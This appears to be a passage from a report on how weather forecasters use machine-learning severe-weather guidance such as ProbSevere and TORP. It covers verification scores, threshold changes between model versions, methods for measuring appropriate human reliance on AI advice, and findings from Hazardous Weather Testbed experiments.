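The scores for TORP (0.36) and ProbSevere's tornado model (0.14) are even less comparable. Each TORP case is one patch of rotation on one radar scan, so a long-lasting tornado can appear many times. A tornado that TORP detected on six scans out of ten would count as six hits and four misses, although a forecaster watching the storm would have seen the alert. Each ProbSevere case is a whole storm, and the model has to anticipate the tornado.

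Tornadoes were also much more common in TORP's data than in the 2018 ProbSevere test. They made up 10.4% of TORP's training cases, which date from 2011 to 2016, but only 0.7% of the ProbSevere storms (about 840 of roughly 120,000). The false alarm ratio tends to be higher for rarer events, even if the product classifies harmless storms correctly just as often. If TORP's test cases had the same share of tornadoes as its training cases, it raised false alarms on about 7% of the non-tornadic cases. In the Western Region's training data, only 1.7% of cases were tornadic. With that share, the same detection rate and the same 7% would produce a false alarm ratio of about 87%. TORP's actual ratio there is 85%, so rarity could explain the false alarms, but it can't explain why TORP detects only 17% of the region's tornadic cases.

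Cintineo and colleagues also scored the warnings that NWS offices issued on the same 227 days. The severe thunderstorm and tornado warnings together had a POD of 76%, a FAR of 53% and a CSI of 0.41. Version 2, at its 80% threshold, had a POD of 48% and a FAR of 47%. For tornado warnings alone, the forecasters' CSI was 0.22 and the product's was 0.14. Forecasters did clearly better than the product used as an automatic warning system. However, the warning statistics are unofficial, and some forecasters were already using version 1 experimentally, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

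### Old thresholds and new versions

The National Weather Service's *Upgrade of Multi-Radar Multi-Sensor (MRMS) to version 12.3* (2025), which announced ProbSevere version 3, describes the new model's output as "more statistically reliable", with better detection and fewer false alarms. A forecaster may not get those benefits if she keeps her version 2 threshold. Version 2's probabilities ran too high, so it performed best at thresholds of 60% to 80%. Version 3 corrects much of that and performs best at 40% to 60%, so a forecaster who still waited for 80% would miss storms that the new model had ranked correctly. Cintineo told forecasters in his 2022 talk to expect to make warning decisions at lower probabilities, and Champion's *ProbSevere_V3 Captures Hail* (2023) repeated the advice from the testbed.

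The tornado model's usual range is lower still. In the 2021 test it was most skilful at probabilities of 30% to 40% and very rarely reached 60%. According to Sieglaff and colleagues, its probabilities generally peak near 60%, compared with about 90% for version 2, because they reflect the noise in the radar's rotation measurements. The imaginary office that treated anything above 50% as a sign of a tornado would therefore ignore most of the storms on which the model was giving useful guidance.

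### The same percentage from two models

Two models can also have different ranges when they forecast the same event. In *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance*, Flora, Varga and colleagues (2026) trained a gradient-boosted tree model and a U-net on forecasts from an experimental storm-scale weather model. Both estimate the chance of severe weather within 36 km of a point during a period two to six hours ahead. The researchers trained them on 75 days from the springs of 2019 to 2023 and tested them on 33.

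The tree model's probabilities stop at 60%, while the U-net's reach 100%. A forecaster who waits for 80% will therefore never see it from the tree model, even when its signal is at its strongest. A 60% from the U-net is some way below its maximum and is probably a little too high, because the U-net over-forecasts between 30% and 80%. The tree model was better calibrated and scored slightly higher overall, but a forecaster who needs to pick out the few most dangerous areas might find the U-net's high values more useful, provided that those forecasts verify.

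When the events also differ, as they do for TORP and ProbSevere, the same number can apply to very different storms. CIMSS's *ProbSevere v4* (2026) describes a successor, still in development, that drops storm outlines. It estimates the chance of any severe hazard within 20 km of each point on a 4 km grid in the next 45 minutes.

Suppose four storms lie within 20 km of a town, and each has an independent 12% chance of becoming severe in the next 45 minutes. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.88⁴, or about 40%. Version 4 could therefore correctly show 40% over the town while each storm was at 12%. A forecaster used to version 3, which gives each storm its own probability, might immediately warn on the nearest storm when they should look more closely at all four. If version 4 replaces version 3, the lesson should start with the definition of the event.

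### How the number moves

A forecaster watches a storm's probability rise and fall, which a verification table does not show because it scores each storm as a yes or a no. In two storms, version 3's probability rose earlier than version 2's. In western New York on 5 April 2023, version 3 gave a storm 58% when version 2 gave it 16%. The warning came 15 minutes after those readings, and the first report of damaging wind came 22 minutes after them. In a storm near Akron, Ohio, in May 2021, version 2 took 10 minutes longer than version 3 to reach 60%. At the 2023 testbed, Champion noted that a Texas storm's hail probability was already 60% at 20:20 UTC, 49 minutes before a report of 1.75-inch hail.

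These examples are successes, and the developers chose the first two to present the new model. They can show a forecaster what a typical rise in probability looks like, but not how often a similar rise occurs without severe weather following. To learn that, she needs to know what fraction of all storms whose probability climbed from 10% to 40% within ten minutes became severe, and how soon. In 2020, Cintineo and colleagues left the relationship between such trends and later severe weather to future work. They did measure version 2's average lead time, which was 30 to 34 minutes before a storm's first severe report, depending on the threshold. That average does not show how many storms had lead times of only five minutes.

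### What to leave to the developers

Forecasters should learn local results before national ones. Version 2's CSI was highest at thresholds of 30% to 40% in much of the Northeast, 40% to 70% in the Southeast, and 60% to 90% from west of the Appalachians to the Great Plains. Scores also varied by season, peaking in March and April and falling to a CSI of about 0.2 in winter. CIMSS has published maps of version 2's scores for each office and threshold, and Sieglaff and colleagues mapped the change in CSI from version 2 to version 3. The old thresholds don't apply to version 3, but an office could use an updated map to choose its starting threshold.

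Forecasters can safely skip many results that help developers choose which model to build but would not help a forecaster decide what to do about a storm. For example, Flora and colleagues compared their models by the area under a curve of detection against false alarms, adjusted for how common severe weather was. They resampled the test data 100 times to check whether the differences were due to chance. The tree model beat the U-net by a statistically significant margin, but the researchers could not say whether the difference was meaningful.

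| Result | Forecaster | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the event, area and period | Yes | Yes |
| POD and FAR at several thresholds, by region and season | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability diagram by storm type, with the number of storms | Yes | Yes |
| Usual range and the values that count as high | Yes | Yes |
| Typical rise before an event, and how often a rise comes to nothing | Yes | Yes |
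| Maximum CSI | When the office sets a threshold | Yes |
| Brier score and Brier skill score | When the office chooses between products | Yes |
| Area under a curve, significance tests, choice of model settings | No | Yes |

The rows for forecasters would fit on one page per product. CIMSS's quick guide for version 3 already has the event definitions and a verification chart. Adding a second chart for shallow storms and a note that the tornado model's most skilful range is 30% to 40% would address two of the most likely misreadings.

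## How can appropriate reliance be measured?

A forecaster can learn a product's failure modes, thresholds and verification results and still follow it on the wrong storms, so an instructor has to measure reliance itself to find out whether a course helped. The easiest data to collect are forecasters' trust ratings, logs of how often they open a product, and counts of how often their warnings match it, but none of these measures appropriate reliance.

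### Trust, use and agreement

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so one can change without the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system with how often they took its advice. People who reported more reliance followed the advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether people followed the advice when it was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether reliance is appropriate.

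Usage logs also don't distinguish appropriate reliance from over-reliance. A log might show that a forecaster sampled TORP on every storm of the evening, but it would look the same whether she was checking TORP against the velocity display or using it to avoid opening that display.

How often a forecaster's decisions agree with a product is a misleading measure of appropriate reliance, because most storms are easy to judge. Suppose a forecaster working on her own would reach the same decision as the product on 930 of 1,000 storms, most of them plainly harmless. Her decisions will match the product 93% of the time even if she never looks at it. If she follows it on 35 of the other 70 storms, agreement rises to 96.5%, whether she chose those 35 well or at random. Eight of the 22 experiments reported agreement, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing the advice.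 Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

### Judging twice

Psychologists who study human advice ask people to make a decision, show them the advice, and let them decide again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, adapted this procedure to AI. They leave out cases in which the first judgement and the advice agree, because nobody can tell then whether the person relied on the advice or on herself. For a yes-or-no decision, that leaves cases in which exactly one of the two is right:

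| First judgement | Guidance | If she switches | If she holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the guidance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Each row gives a rate:

Switching rate = switches / all cases in which she was wrong and the guidance was right

Holding rate = holds / all cases in which she was right and the guidance was wrong

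Schemmer and colleagues tried the method on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it most. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half. The switching rate was 30% without the highlighted words and 39% with them, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The holding rate was 72% without them and 69% with them, a difference chance could easily explain.

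Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 in one group and 4.40 in the other, so an evaluator with only trust ratings would have seen no effect. Within the groups, people who reported more trust switched to the advice more often when it was right and kept their own answer less often when it was wrong.

An evaluator needs to measure how often forecasters keep their own judgement both when the guidance is wrong and when it is right, because those who resist wrong guidance may simply be resisting all guidance. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake news. People kept their answer in 80% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, but also in 66% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong. The AI correctly contradicted them in 21% of all cases and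 wrongly in 13%. By these figures, they gained about 4.5 correct answers per 100 cases, whereas following the AI at every disagreement would have gained 8.

Some of the participants were medical specialists, but 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people. Researchers studying forecasters will find the method more useful than the rates it has produced so far.

### A course that raises one rate and lowers the other

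Suppose that, of the 70 storms on which the forecaster and the product disagree, the product is right on 40 and the forecaster on 30. She then takes a course and works through a similar set of storms.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, of the 40 where only the product is right | 24 (60%) | 32 (80%) |
| Holds, of the 30 where only she is right | 21 (70%) | 15 (50%) |
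| Correct calls lost by switching | 9 | 15 |
| Net gain from the product | 15 | 17 |

The net gain rose by two calls, so the course would look like a success in a report that gave only the total. But the forecaster now gives way to wrong advice half the time, up from 30% before the course.

Signal-detection theory can separate a better eye for good advice from a greater willingness to switch. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, sets out the formulas. Here H is the switching rate, F is the share of wrong advice she accepts (one minus the holding rate), and z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve:

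Sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the forecaster tells good advice from bad more reliably, and a lower c means that she switches more readily. Her d′ hardly changed, from 0.78 before the course to 0.84 after it, but her c fell from 0.14 to −0.42. If only her c had changed, she would have made about 46 correct calls on the 70 storms, compared with 45 before the course and 47 after it. Roughly half of the small improvement therefore came from following the product more.

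The improvement may also be luck. If her decisions were independent of one another and nothing about her had changed, her number of correct calls would differ by six or more between two sets of 70 storms about a third of the time.

Experiments have found similar trade-offs. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised the switching rate compared with explanations that listed important features, but lowered the holding rate compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised total appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%).

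### Comparison with the best possible decisions

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure how much each kind of mistake worsens a person's performance. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's first judgement and the AI's recommendation, and always makes the better choice. They then calculate how well this ideal decision-maker would do if it had to follow the AI as often as the person did. The resulting drop in performance is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The rest of the person's shortfall is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases.

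If the screen in the example always shows enough evidence to settle a disagreement, the ideal forecaster follows the product on 40 of the 70 storms and gets all 70 right.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Storms on which she follows the product | 33 | 47 |
| Ideal score | 70 | 70 |
| Ideal score at her rate of following | 63 | 63 |
| Her score | 45 | 47 |
| Reliance loss | 7 | 7 |
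| Discrimination loss | 18 | 16 |

Before the course, the forecaster followed the product seven fewer times than she should have, and afterwards seven more. She lost seven correct calls each way. In both cases she lost more than twice as many by following it on the wrong storms, so a second course that told her to trust the product less would address the smaller problem.

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the two judgements could add. Here that is 30 correct calls beyond the 40 that always following the product would give. The results can then be compared across experiments with different tasks and payments.

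Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions. The original researchers had concluded that explanations failed to help because people relied too much on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggested that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail. The same reasoning supports teaching forecasters the failure modes of machine-learning guidance.

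The method's weak point is that its ideal score can be unreachable. Some storms that mislead TORP leave no sign that a forecaster could find, so comparing her with an ideal score of 70 penalizes her for those errors. To address this, Guo and colleagues also calculated a lower ideal score, based only on what works for groups of similar cases, and their conclusions held under both estimates. The framework also assumes a choice between two answers and requires a record of what the person would have decided alone.

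### Why warnings are harder to score

Only about 0.7% of the storms in the 2018 test of ProbSevere version 2 produced a tornado, so a researcher would need about 4,300 storms to collect 30 tornadic ones, and the forecaster and the product would disagree on only some of them. In practice, researchers have to choose the cases, as Schemmer and colleagues did. The choice affects the net gain. With 30 storms on which only the product was right and 40 on which only the forecaster was right, the same switching and holding rates would have given a net gain of 6 calls before training and 4 after it, so the course would have appeared to do harm. An evaluator can report the two rates from a hand-picked set, but should recalculate the net gain for the mix of storms that forecasters face.

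Storm reports are incomplete, so some correct warnings are recorded as false alarms. Suppose a forecaster and the product disagree on 70 storms, and each time the product favors a tornado warning and she does not. Tornadoes occur on 40 of the storms, but 10 go unreported. The record then shows that the product was right on 30 storms and the forecaster on 40, and it counts her as over-relying whenever she followed the product on one of the 10. If she treated those 10 like the other tornadic storms, her recorded net gain could fall from 3 calls before the course to 1 after it, even though her true net gain rose from 15 to 17. Missing reports therefore penalize forecasters who warn more. Researchers could use only storms that crossed well-populated areas, where reports are more complete, but the results might not hold for ranchland.

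Misses and false alarms also do different kinds of harm. *Seeing Inside the Storm* (2026), which presents a machine-learning rainfall nowcast, notes that false alarms disrupt people's lives and erode trust in warnings, while misses put people in danger. With complete reports, the course in the example led the forecaster to catch 8 more tornadoes and issue 6 more false alarms. If one missed tornado is as bad as four false alarms, the net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 26 false alarms (8 × 4 − 6).

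Suppose instead that she would have warned on all 70 storms and the product pointed against warning. The switching and holding rates are the same, but the course prevents 8 false alarms and causes 6 more misses, a net loss equivalent to 16 false alarms. Evaluators should therefore report separate results for cases in which guidance leads a forecaster to warn and cases in which it leads her not to.

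### Decisions that never stop

Forecasters reassess a storm repeatedly as new information arrives. ProbSevere updates every two minutes, and a forecaster has often seen several values by the time she has formed her own view, so there is no clear judgment from before she saw the guidance to compare with her later one. Guidance may also change when she warns rather than whether she does. If she would have warned at 20:12 on her own but the product prompts her to warn at 20:05, the two rates leave this storm out because she and the product agreed in the end, even though the town got seven more minutes of warning. Raees and Papangelis found that most experiments study single decisions and that few follow reliance over time.

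A simulation could create a "before" by hiding the product, pausing the replay at set times, and asking the forecaster for her probability of a tornado. It would then show the product and ask again. For probabilities, researchers can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the only common measure of reliance that suits numerical answers:

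Weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (guidance − first answer)

A forecaster who moves from 20% to 50% when the product gives 65% has a weight of advice of 30/45, or 0.67. This measures only how far she moved. If the product just reflects rotation she has already examined, she should hardly move at all. Comparing the Brier scores of her first and second forecasts over many storms would show whether moving improved them.

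Asking forecasters for their own judgement before they see the guidance changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people who commit to an answer first may become less likely to over-rely on advice, or may cling to that answer and neglect good advice. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people who judged first followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. A forecaster who judges first in a simulation may therefore resist bad guidance better than she would on shift.

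Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the first judgement from people who work without advice. Researchers could randomly assign half of the forecasters to replay the storm without the product. Nobody would have to pause during the replay, and the researchers could compare warning times as well as decisions. The comparison would show the guidance's average effect, but not which forecasters it had influenced.

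### Judging a decision by its outcome

Both of Schemmer's rates depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance. They distinguish it from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right at the time of the decision.

The difference remains after averaging over many storms. In the earlier case of 100 storms with a well-calibrated tornado probability of 65%, a forecaster should warn on all of them if nothing on the screen separates them and a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm. If her own reading was against a warning every time, her switching rate would be 100% and her holding rate 0%. An instructor who saw only the holding rate might conclude that she had stopped thinking for herself, but an ideal decision-maker with the same information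 would also have warned on every storm.

A low holding rate is evidence of poor judgement only on storms where the forecaster could have seen that the guidance was wrong. A fair test would include failures with a visible sign, such as noisy velocity data or an outline that suddenly doubles in size, and score them separately from failures without one. Reviewers should sort the failures using the data available at decision time, before they learn what the storm did. Once they know that a tornado formed, they may see signs of it that no forecaster could have recognised.

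## What happened when briefed forecasters used the guidance in testbeds?

Most of the evidence on how NWS forecasters use machine-learning guidance comes from the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, which ran its 2021 and 2022 experiments online because of the pandemic. Researchers run the experiments mainly to improve products before release, so they brief everyone who will use one. As a result, there is only indirect evidence of what the briefing itself achieved.

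*Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports on a test of storm probabilities derived from the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS), an experimental weather model that produces 18 slightly different forecasts of the same storms every half hour. *The 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed Experimental Warning Program Radar Convective Applications Experiment* (Sandmæl, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports forecasters' opinions of TORP and of the New Mesocyclone Detection Algorithm (NMDA), which finds rotation in storms with fixed rules instead of machine learning.

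A longer series of tests, from 2014 to 2017, tried out software for probabilistic warnings, in which the forecaster outlines a moving area of danger and gives it a probability that changes with time. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes the series, in which ProbSevere supplied a first guess from 2015. *Correcting, Improving, and Verifying Automated Guidance in a New Warning Paradigm* (Harrison, 2018) analyses the 2017 round.

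| Experiment | Participants | Preparation | Group without the product | Count of wrong guidance followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoFS probabilities, 2022 | Two NWS forecasters and four to six others in each group | Overview at the start of each session | Yes | No |
| TORP and NMDA, 2021 | 16 NWS and 2 Air Force forecasters | Reading in advance, an overview and two practice cases | No | No |
| Probabilistic warnings with ProbSevere, 2017 | 9 NWS forecasters | A day spent mainly on learning, plus verification results | No | No |

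The preparation was short. The two practice cases in 2021 took about three and a half hours in total, and in 2022 participants used the guidance on two or three days at most.

### Outlooks with and without the guidance

On 25 weekdays in May and early June 2022, two groups drew maps of the chance of severe hail, severe wind and tornadoes in each of two one-hour periods. They started about two hours ahead and finalized the maps as the first hour began, so the task falls between the Storm Prediction Center's daily outlooks and a warning. Both groups could use the standard WoFS products, and one also had the machine-learning guidance, which gave each predicted storm track a probability for each hazard. Researchers assigned participants at random and moved them between the groups during the week.

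The NWS forecasters with the guidance drew better outlooks for all three hazards. Flora and colleagues scored the outlooks by the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the share of forecasts that verified. The guided forecasters scored 20% to 25% higher than the unguided ones for hail and wind. For tornadoes they scored more than 50% higher, but the experiment had only 70 tornado reports. The guided forecasters' probabilities were also the best calibrated. Participants who rated the previous day's maps on a five-point scale preferred the guided forecasters' maps for every hazard.

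The guidance enlarged the forecast areas on some days and shrank them on others. On 3 May it highlighted north-west Ohio, where the ordinary WoFS output had only a weak wind signal. The guided forecasters included that area, and wind reports confirmed the threat there. Their total wind area that day was nearly ten times the size of the unguided forecasters'. On 26 May the unguided area was six times larger than the guided one, and one guided forecaster's small area fitted the wind reports well. This suggests the guidance did more than make people more willing to forecast severe weather, which would have enlarged their areas on most days whether or not the storms justified it.

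When forecasters with the guidance did badly, those without it did badly too, which is mild evidence that wrong guidance seldom misled forecasters. But this evidence comes from comparing cases, and the researchers did not count how often forecasters followed wrong guidance. They acknowledge that participants may have trusted the guidance too much.

The size of the improvement is uncertain for other reasons. Facilitators opened each guided session with an overview of both WoFS and the machine-learning products, and the paper mentions no such overview for the control group. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from forecasters understanding WoFS better. But both groups used the same website, and only an honour system kept the control group from looking at the guidance. Any control forecasters who did look would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

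The wind result has another weakness. Storm reports were used both to train the models and to score the outlooks, and some of them describe trees brought down by winds below the severe threshold. A model that has learned where such reports occur could raise a forecaster's score without making her better at finding severe wind. Flora and colleagues suggest this possibility themselves.

The other participants, who included researchers and model developers, also benefited. The average of their guided outlooks scored about as well as an NWS forecaster's unguided outlook, or better. This comparison favors the group, because averaging several people's probabilities usually improves them. It still suggests that people can benefit from the guidance after a very brief introduction.

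The facilitators also told both groups that a one-hour outlook should have smaller areas and higher probabilities than a daily one. This advice was harder to apply. When participants gave wind probabilities above 40%, severe wind occurred more often than they forecast.

### More products to look at

Forecasters who had the guidance reported looking at more products than the control group did. They often reported 11 or more, while the control group commonly reported 10 or fewer. The researchers had expected the guidance to save work, since each probability condenses many WoFS fields into one number. The experiment did not measure effort directly, and the product counts are only a rough guide to workload because participants estimated them and may have counted two versions of the same field as two products.

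Flora and colleagues think participants looked at more products because they turned to other WoFS output to check the guidance when it highlighted an unexpected area. Such checking would be the opposite of automation bias, and it could explain part of the improvement in the outlooks. However, earlier studies found no consistent link between the number of products a forecaster views and the quality of the forecast. A warning forecaster would also have much less time for these checks.

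The guided group produced better outlooks than the control group but was not significantly more confident. Most guided participants said the guidance had raised their confidence, but such statements prove little without a comparison group. Many used the guidance to adjust a forecast they had already drawn, and raised their probabilities when it matched their own forecast.

Participants could also click on a storm to see five of the model's inputs and how their values compared with those of past severe storms. Some participants understood the guidance better after using this display, while others hardly opened it or found that it added to an already crowded screen. Forecasters in the AI2ES interviews had been similarly divided.

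### Warning decisions with TORP and the mesocyclone algorithm

The 2021 experiment came closer to real warning work. In each of three weeks, six forecasters used TORP and NMDA on a version of AWIPS running on remote servers. They had 2 to 29 years of warning experience, with a median of 9.5 among the NWS forecasters. They worked in pairs on three main archived cases, from New York, Indiana and Oklahoma, and on live storms or extra archived cases in the afternoons. A facilitator sat in on each pair's video call. Afterwards the forecasters filled in surveys, discussed the case and wrote blog posts. Sandmæl and colleagues wanted ideas for improving the products, so they chose not to have a control group.

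All 18 forecasters rated TORP's ability to detect tornadoes as good or very good, and 94% agreed that it increased their confidence in warning situations. When asked after each case whether TORP had helped to increase tornado warning lead time, they said yes 71% of the time, though the surveys recorded only their impression of the lead time. Many said that with TORP's support they would no longer wait for one more radar scan before warning. Skipping that scan gains time if it would have confirmed the tornado, but produces a false alarm if it would have shown the rotation weakening.

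The guidance clearly changed some decisions. In one simulation, a forecaster missed a weak tornado in a line of storms, then noticed that TORP had given it a higher probability than other rotation in the line. When TORP gave another area of rotation the same 40% to 45% probability, the forecaster issued a tornado warning, and a tornado followed 10 to 12 minutes later. Another forecaster issued a warning for a storm that would have seemed harmless on radar without the guidance, and a tornado report soon confirmed the warning.

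These are examples of appropriate reliance, but they are successes that people chose to report. The forecaster in the first example had in effect learned a threshold from a single tornado. All 18 forecasters worked on the Oklahoma squall line of 21 October 2019. If the example came from that simulation, applying the new threshold to the whole line would also have produced false alarms.

The forecasters were also comparing TORP with a very poor tool, the radar network's older tornado algorithm, whose detection rate studies put at 5% to 17%. Five of the 18 had never used it, and most of the others rarely or never did. Unsurprisingly, all 18 chose TORP when the alternatives were the old algorithm or neither.

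Forecasters said they avoided the old algorithm because of its false alarms and because instructors and experienced colleagues advised against it. This suggests that what forecasters hear in training can influence whether they use a product at all. It was reasonable to tell them not to use an algorithm that missed most tornadoes, but TORP is often right, so advice about it needs to be more complicated.

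Forecasters used NMDA in a similar way, to decide which storms to examine first and to support warnings they were already considering. Eight of the 18 said it had made them consider warning on a storm they would not otherwise have noticed, and four more said maybe. Most would not warn based on NMDA alone. It added more to their confidence on lines of storms and marginal storms than on isolated supercells, where the radar data were already clear. This pattern is sensible because it avoids counting the same rotation twice.

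The share of forecasters who rated NMDA's detection as good or better rose from 67% in a 2019 experiment to 83% in 2021. The first survey had only 33 answers and the second 18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. By the end of the 2021 week, 15 of the 18 forecasters were more confident about using NMDA in warning decisions than at the start. They attributed this partly to seeing NMDA succeed and fail in many kinds of storm, so practice may have contributed more than the initial overview.

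### Forecasting how a probability will change

The probabilistic-warning software required forecasters to draw a line showing how the chance of severe weather would change until the warning ended. Forecasters said they had little direct experience of how these probabilities usually change in different situations. They would have had few severe storms to learn from. In spring 2015, fewer than 1% of ProbSevere's outlines belonged to a storm that produced a severe-weather report.

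Before 2017 the software suggested a straight line from the current probability down to zero at the end of the warning. For a 45-minute warning, a probability of 90% would fall to 50% after 20 minutes, whatever the type of storm. Harrison replaced the line with the average of several machine-learning models that predicted ProbSevere's future values from a storm's history and surroundings. On test storms from June 2015, the predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points up to ten minutes ahead and 23 points after that. They followed the general trend but smoothed out sudden jumps, so a forecaster who learned from them would underestimate how abruptly ProbSevere's values can change.

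Nine forecasters used these predictions in 2017 on three archived outbreaks in the Plains, each lasting about two hours. They issued 2,428 versions of their warnings on 186 storm outlines. The median probability they gave was 95% at the start and 88% after 20 minutes, compared with 90% and 77% for the models. For individual predictions, the median difference was about 3 percentage points, and when forecasters changed a probability, they usually raised it.

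Harrison interprets the small changes as a sign that forecasters generally trusted or agreed with the models. However, none of the forecasters drew a trend before seeing the models' version. A busy forecaster may have left a plausible trend alone without thinking much about it, which would look the same in the results.

The accuracy results can't settle this, because Harrison judged the trends by how well they matched ProbSevere's later probabilities. A forecaster who copied the models on a storm that ProbSevere overrated would have scored well. Forecasters also had few occasions to disagree with the models, because the cases were major outbreaks and ProbSevere gave a probability above 90% to nearly every storm on which they warned.

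Some of the disagreement arose because the screen labeled the models' probability of severe weather "forecast confidence". Forecasters tended to stay close to the models at first and then lower their own probabilities at longer lead times, apparently because they felt less sure, although ProbSevere's probability often stayed high. Better training could explain what the number means, but changing the label would be simpler.

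Forecasters used ProbSevere's current value as their starting point more often in 2017 than in 2016. Harrison gives the increase as roughly sixfold in one chapter and about 25% in another. Both could be correct if the second figure is in percentage points, as with a hypothetical rise from 5% to 30% of warnings, but Harrison does not explain the difference.

Karstens and colleagues link the yearly increases in use to improvements in the software, the guidance and the techniques. The 2017 forecasters had also received Harrison's verification results for ProbSevere, and three of the nine had attended an earlier round. Because several things changed at once, it is impossible to tell how much the verification results contributed.

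In the 2017 experiment, Harrison tested the forecasters' overrides by scoring the warnings both as issued and with the forecasters' changes to area and motion removed. About 75% of the issued warning areas contained the storm report when it occurred, compared with 70% for the automation alone. When Harrison removed only the extra margin that forecasters had added around the storm, the figure was 69%. The forecasters' advantage at the time of the event therefore came from making the areas bigger, which also puts more people under a warning unnecessarily.

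The automated areas did better 20 to 30 minutes before a report, while the forecasters' areas did better more than 35 minutes before one. Because the forecaster had already chosen which storms to warn on in every version, the test can show whether she improved a warning's shape and path, but not whether she was right to issue it.

### When the product was wrong

Forecasters' main complaint about TORP was false detections. Most of these had probabilities between 0% and 20%, and forecasters recognised them as clutter or noise but still counted them as false alarms. During the second week, the staff added a slider that hides detections below a chosen probability. Most forecasters in the third week found it sufficient. The slider makes the screen easier to read, but it can hide real tornadoes that TORP gives low probabilities.

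Velocity errors caused more trouble because they could produce higher probabilities. Many forecasters told Sandmæl and colleagues that they accepted false alarms more readily once they understood how and why TORP responded to bad data. They wanted its training documents to emphasise the common errors.

This is the most direct evidence from the 2021 experiment that an explanation changed how forecasters felt about a product, but it does not show that they made better decisions. A forecaster who understands side-lobe errors may set one bad detection aside and keep using TORP, as an instructor would want, or she may just become more tolerant of false alarms. To tell which happened, the researchers would have had to check whether she recognised the next error.

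When TORP and NMDA marked the same place, some forecasters took this as a sign that the rotation was real and not caused by bad velocity data. NMDA does add information, because it examines several heights in the storm while TORP used only the lowest scan, but bad velocity data from one radar could still cause false detections in both. Another forecaster knew that the two products measured different things but still had to stop and work out why the colours of their marks suggested different levels of danger for the same rotation.

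NSSL's testbed blog has a clearer example of preparation helping forecasters understand a failure in the guidance. Forecasters working on the Louisville, Kentucky, area noticed that radar data suggested lightning in some weak storms while LightningCast's probabilities stayed below 10%. They talked to John Cintineo, one of LightningCast's developers, and looked back at their testbed training. They concluded that high cloud was probably hiding the storms from the satellite, and the probabilities later rose.

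The forecasters had noticed the conflict, and the training helped them explain it. They could also ask a developer, which a forecaster on a night shift in her own office could not. In another post, a forecaster wondered why some LightningCast contours did not close and whether the lightning sensor's coverage was responsible, but the post includes no answer.

### What the briefing contributed

In the 2022 experiment, one group of forecasters had the guidance and an overview of it, and the other had neither. The difference between their outlooks is therefore the combined effect of the guidance and the overview. Suppose the group with both had scored 122 and the group with neither had scored 100. If a third group with only the guidance had also scored 122, the overview would have added nothing. If that group had scored 95, the guidance would have done harm without the overview. The experiment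 had no such group, so its results are compatible with either possibility.

The 2021 and 2017 experiments cannot measure even the combined effect, because every forecaster had the product. They are better suited to showing what confuses forecasters. The misread label, the conflicting colours and the request for lessons on velocity errors may be more useful to an instructor than the approval ratings.

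These results are all harder to apply to the whole workforce because the forecasters were volunteers. In 2022, forecasters applied to take part and regional offices selected them. In 2021, the organisers chose applicants mainly by why they said they were interested. Random assignment in 2022 put enthusiasts in both groups, so the comparison between groups is still fair, but it doesn't show how sceptical forecasters would have used the guidance. They might gain less from it when it is right and lose less when it is wrong. Flora and colleagues cite research in which novices were more likely to adopt new guidance when they did not know its errors and biases, so a short, favourable briefing could be a particular problem for keen beginners.

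A forecaster in a simulation may follow the guidance more quickly than she would in her own office, because she can warn on a 45% TORP probability without closing any schools or straining the public's patience. But she also has a partner and a facilitator asking what she sees, and perhaps more time to check the velocity display than she would have while answering calls from emergency managers. These conditions could have the opposite effect. The 2016 tests of probabilistic warnings brought in emergency managers and broadcasters, whose simulated decisions fed back to the forecasters. This made the exercise more realistic but harder to interpret.

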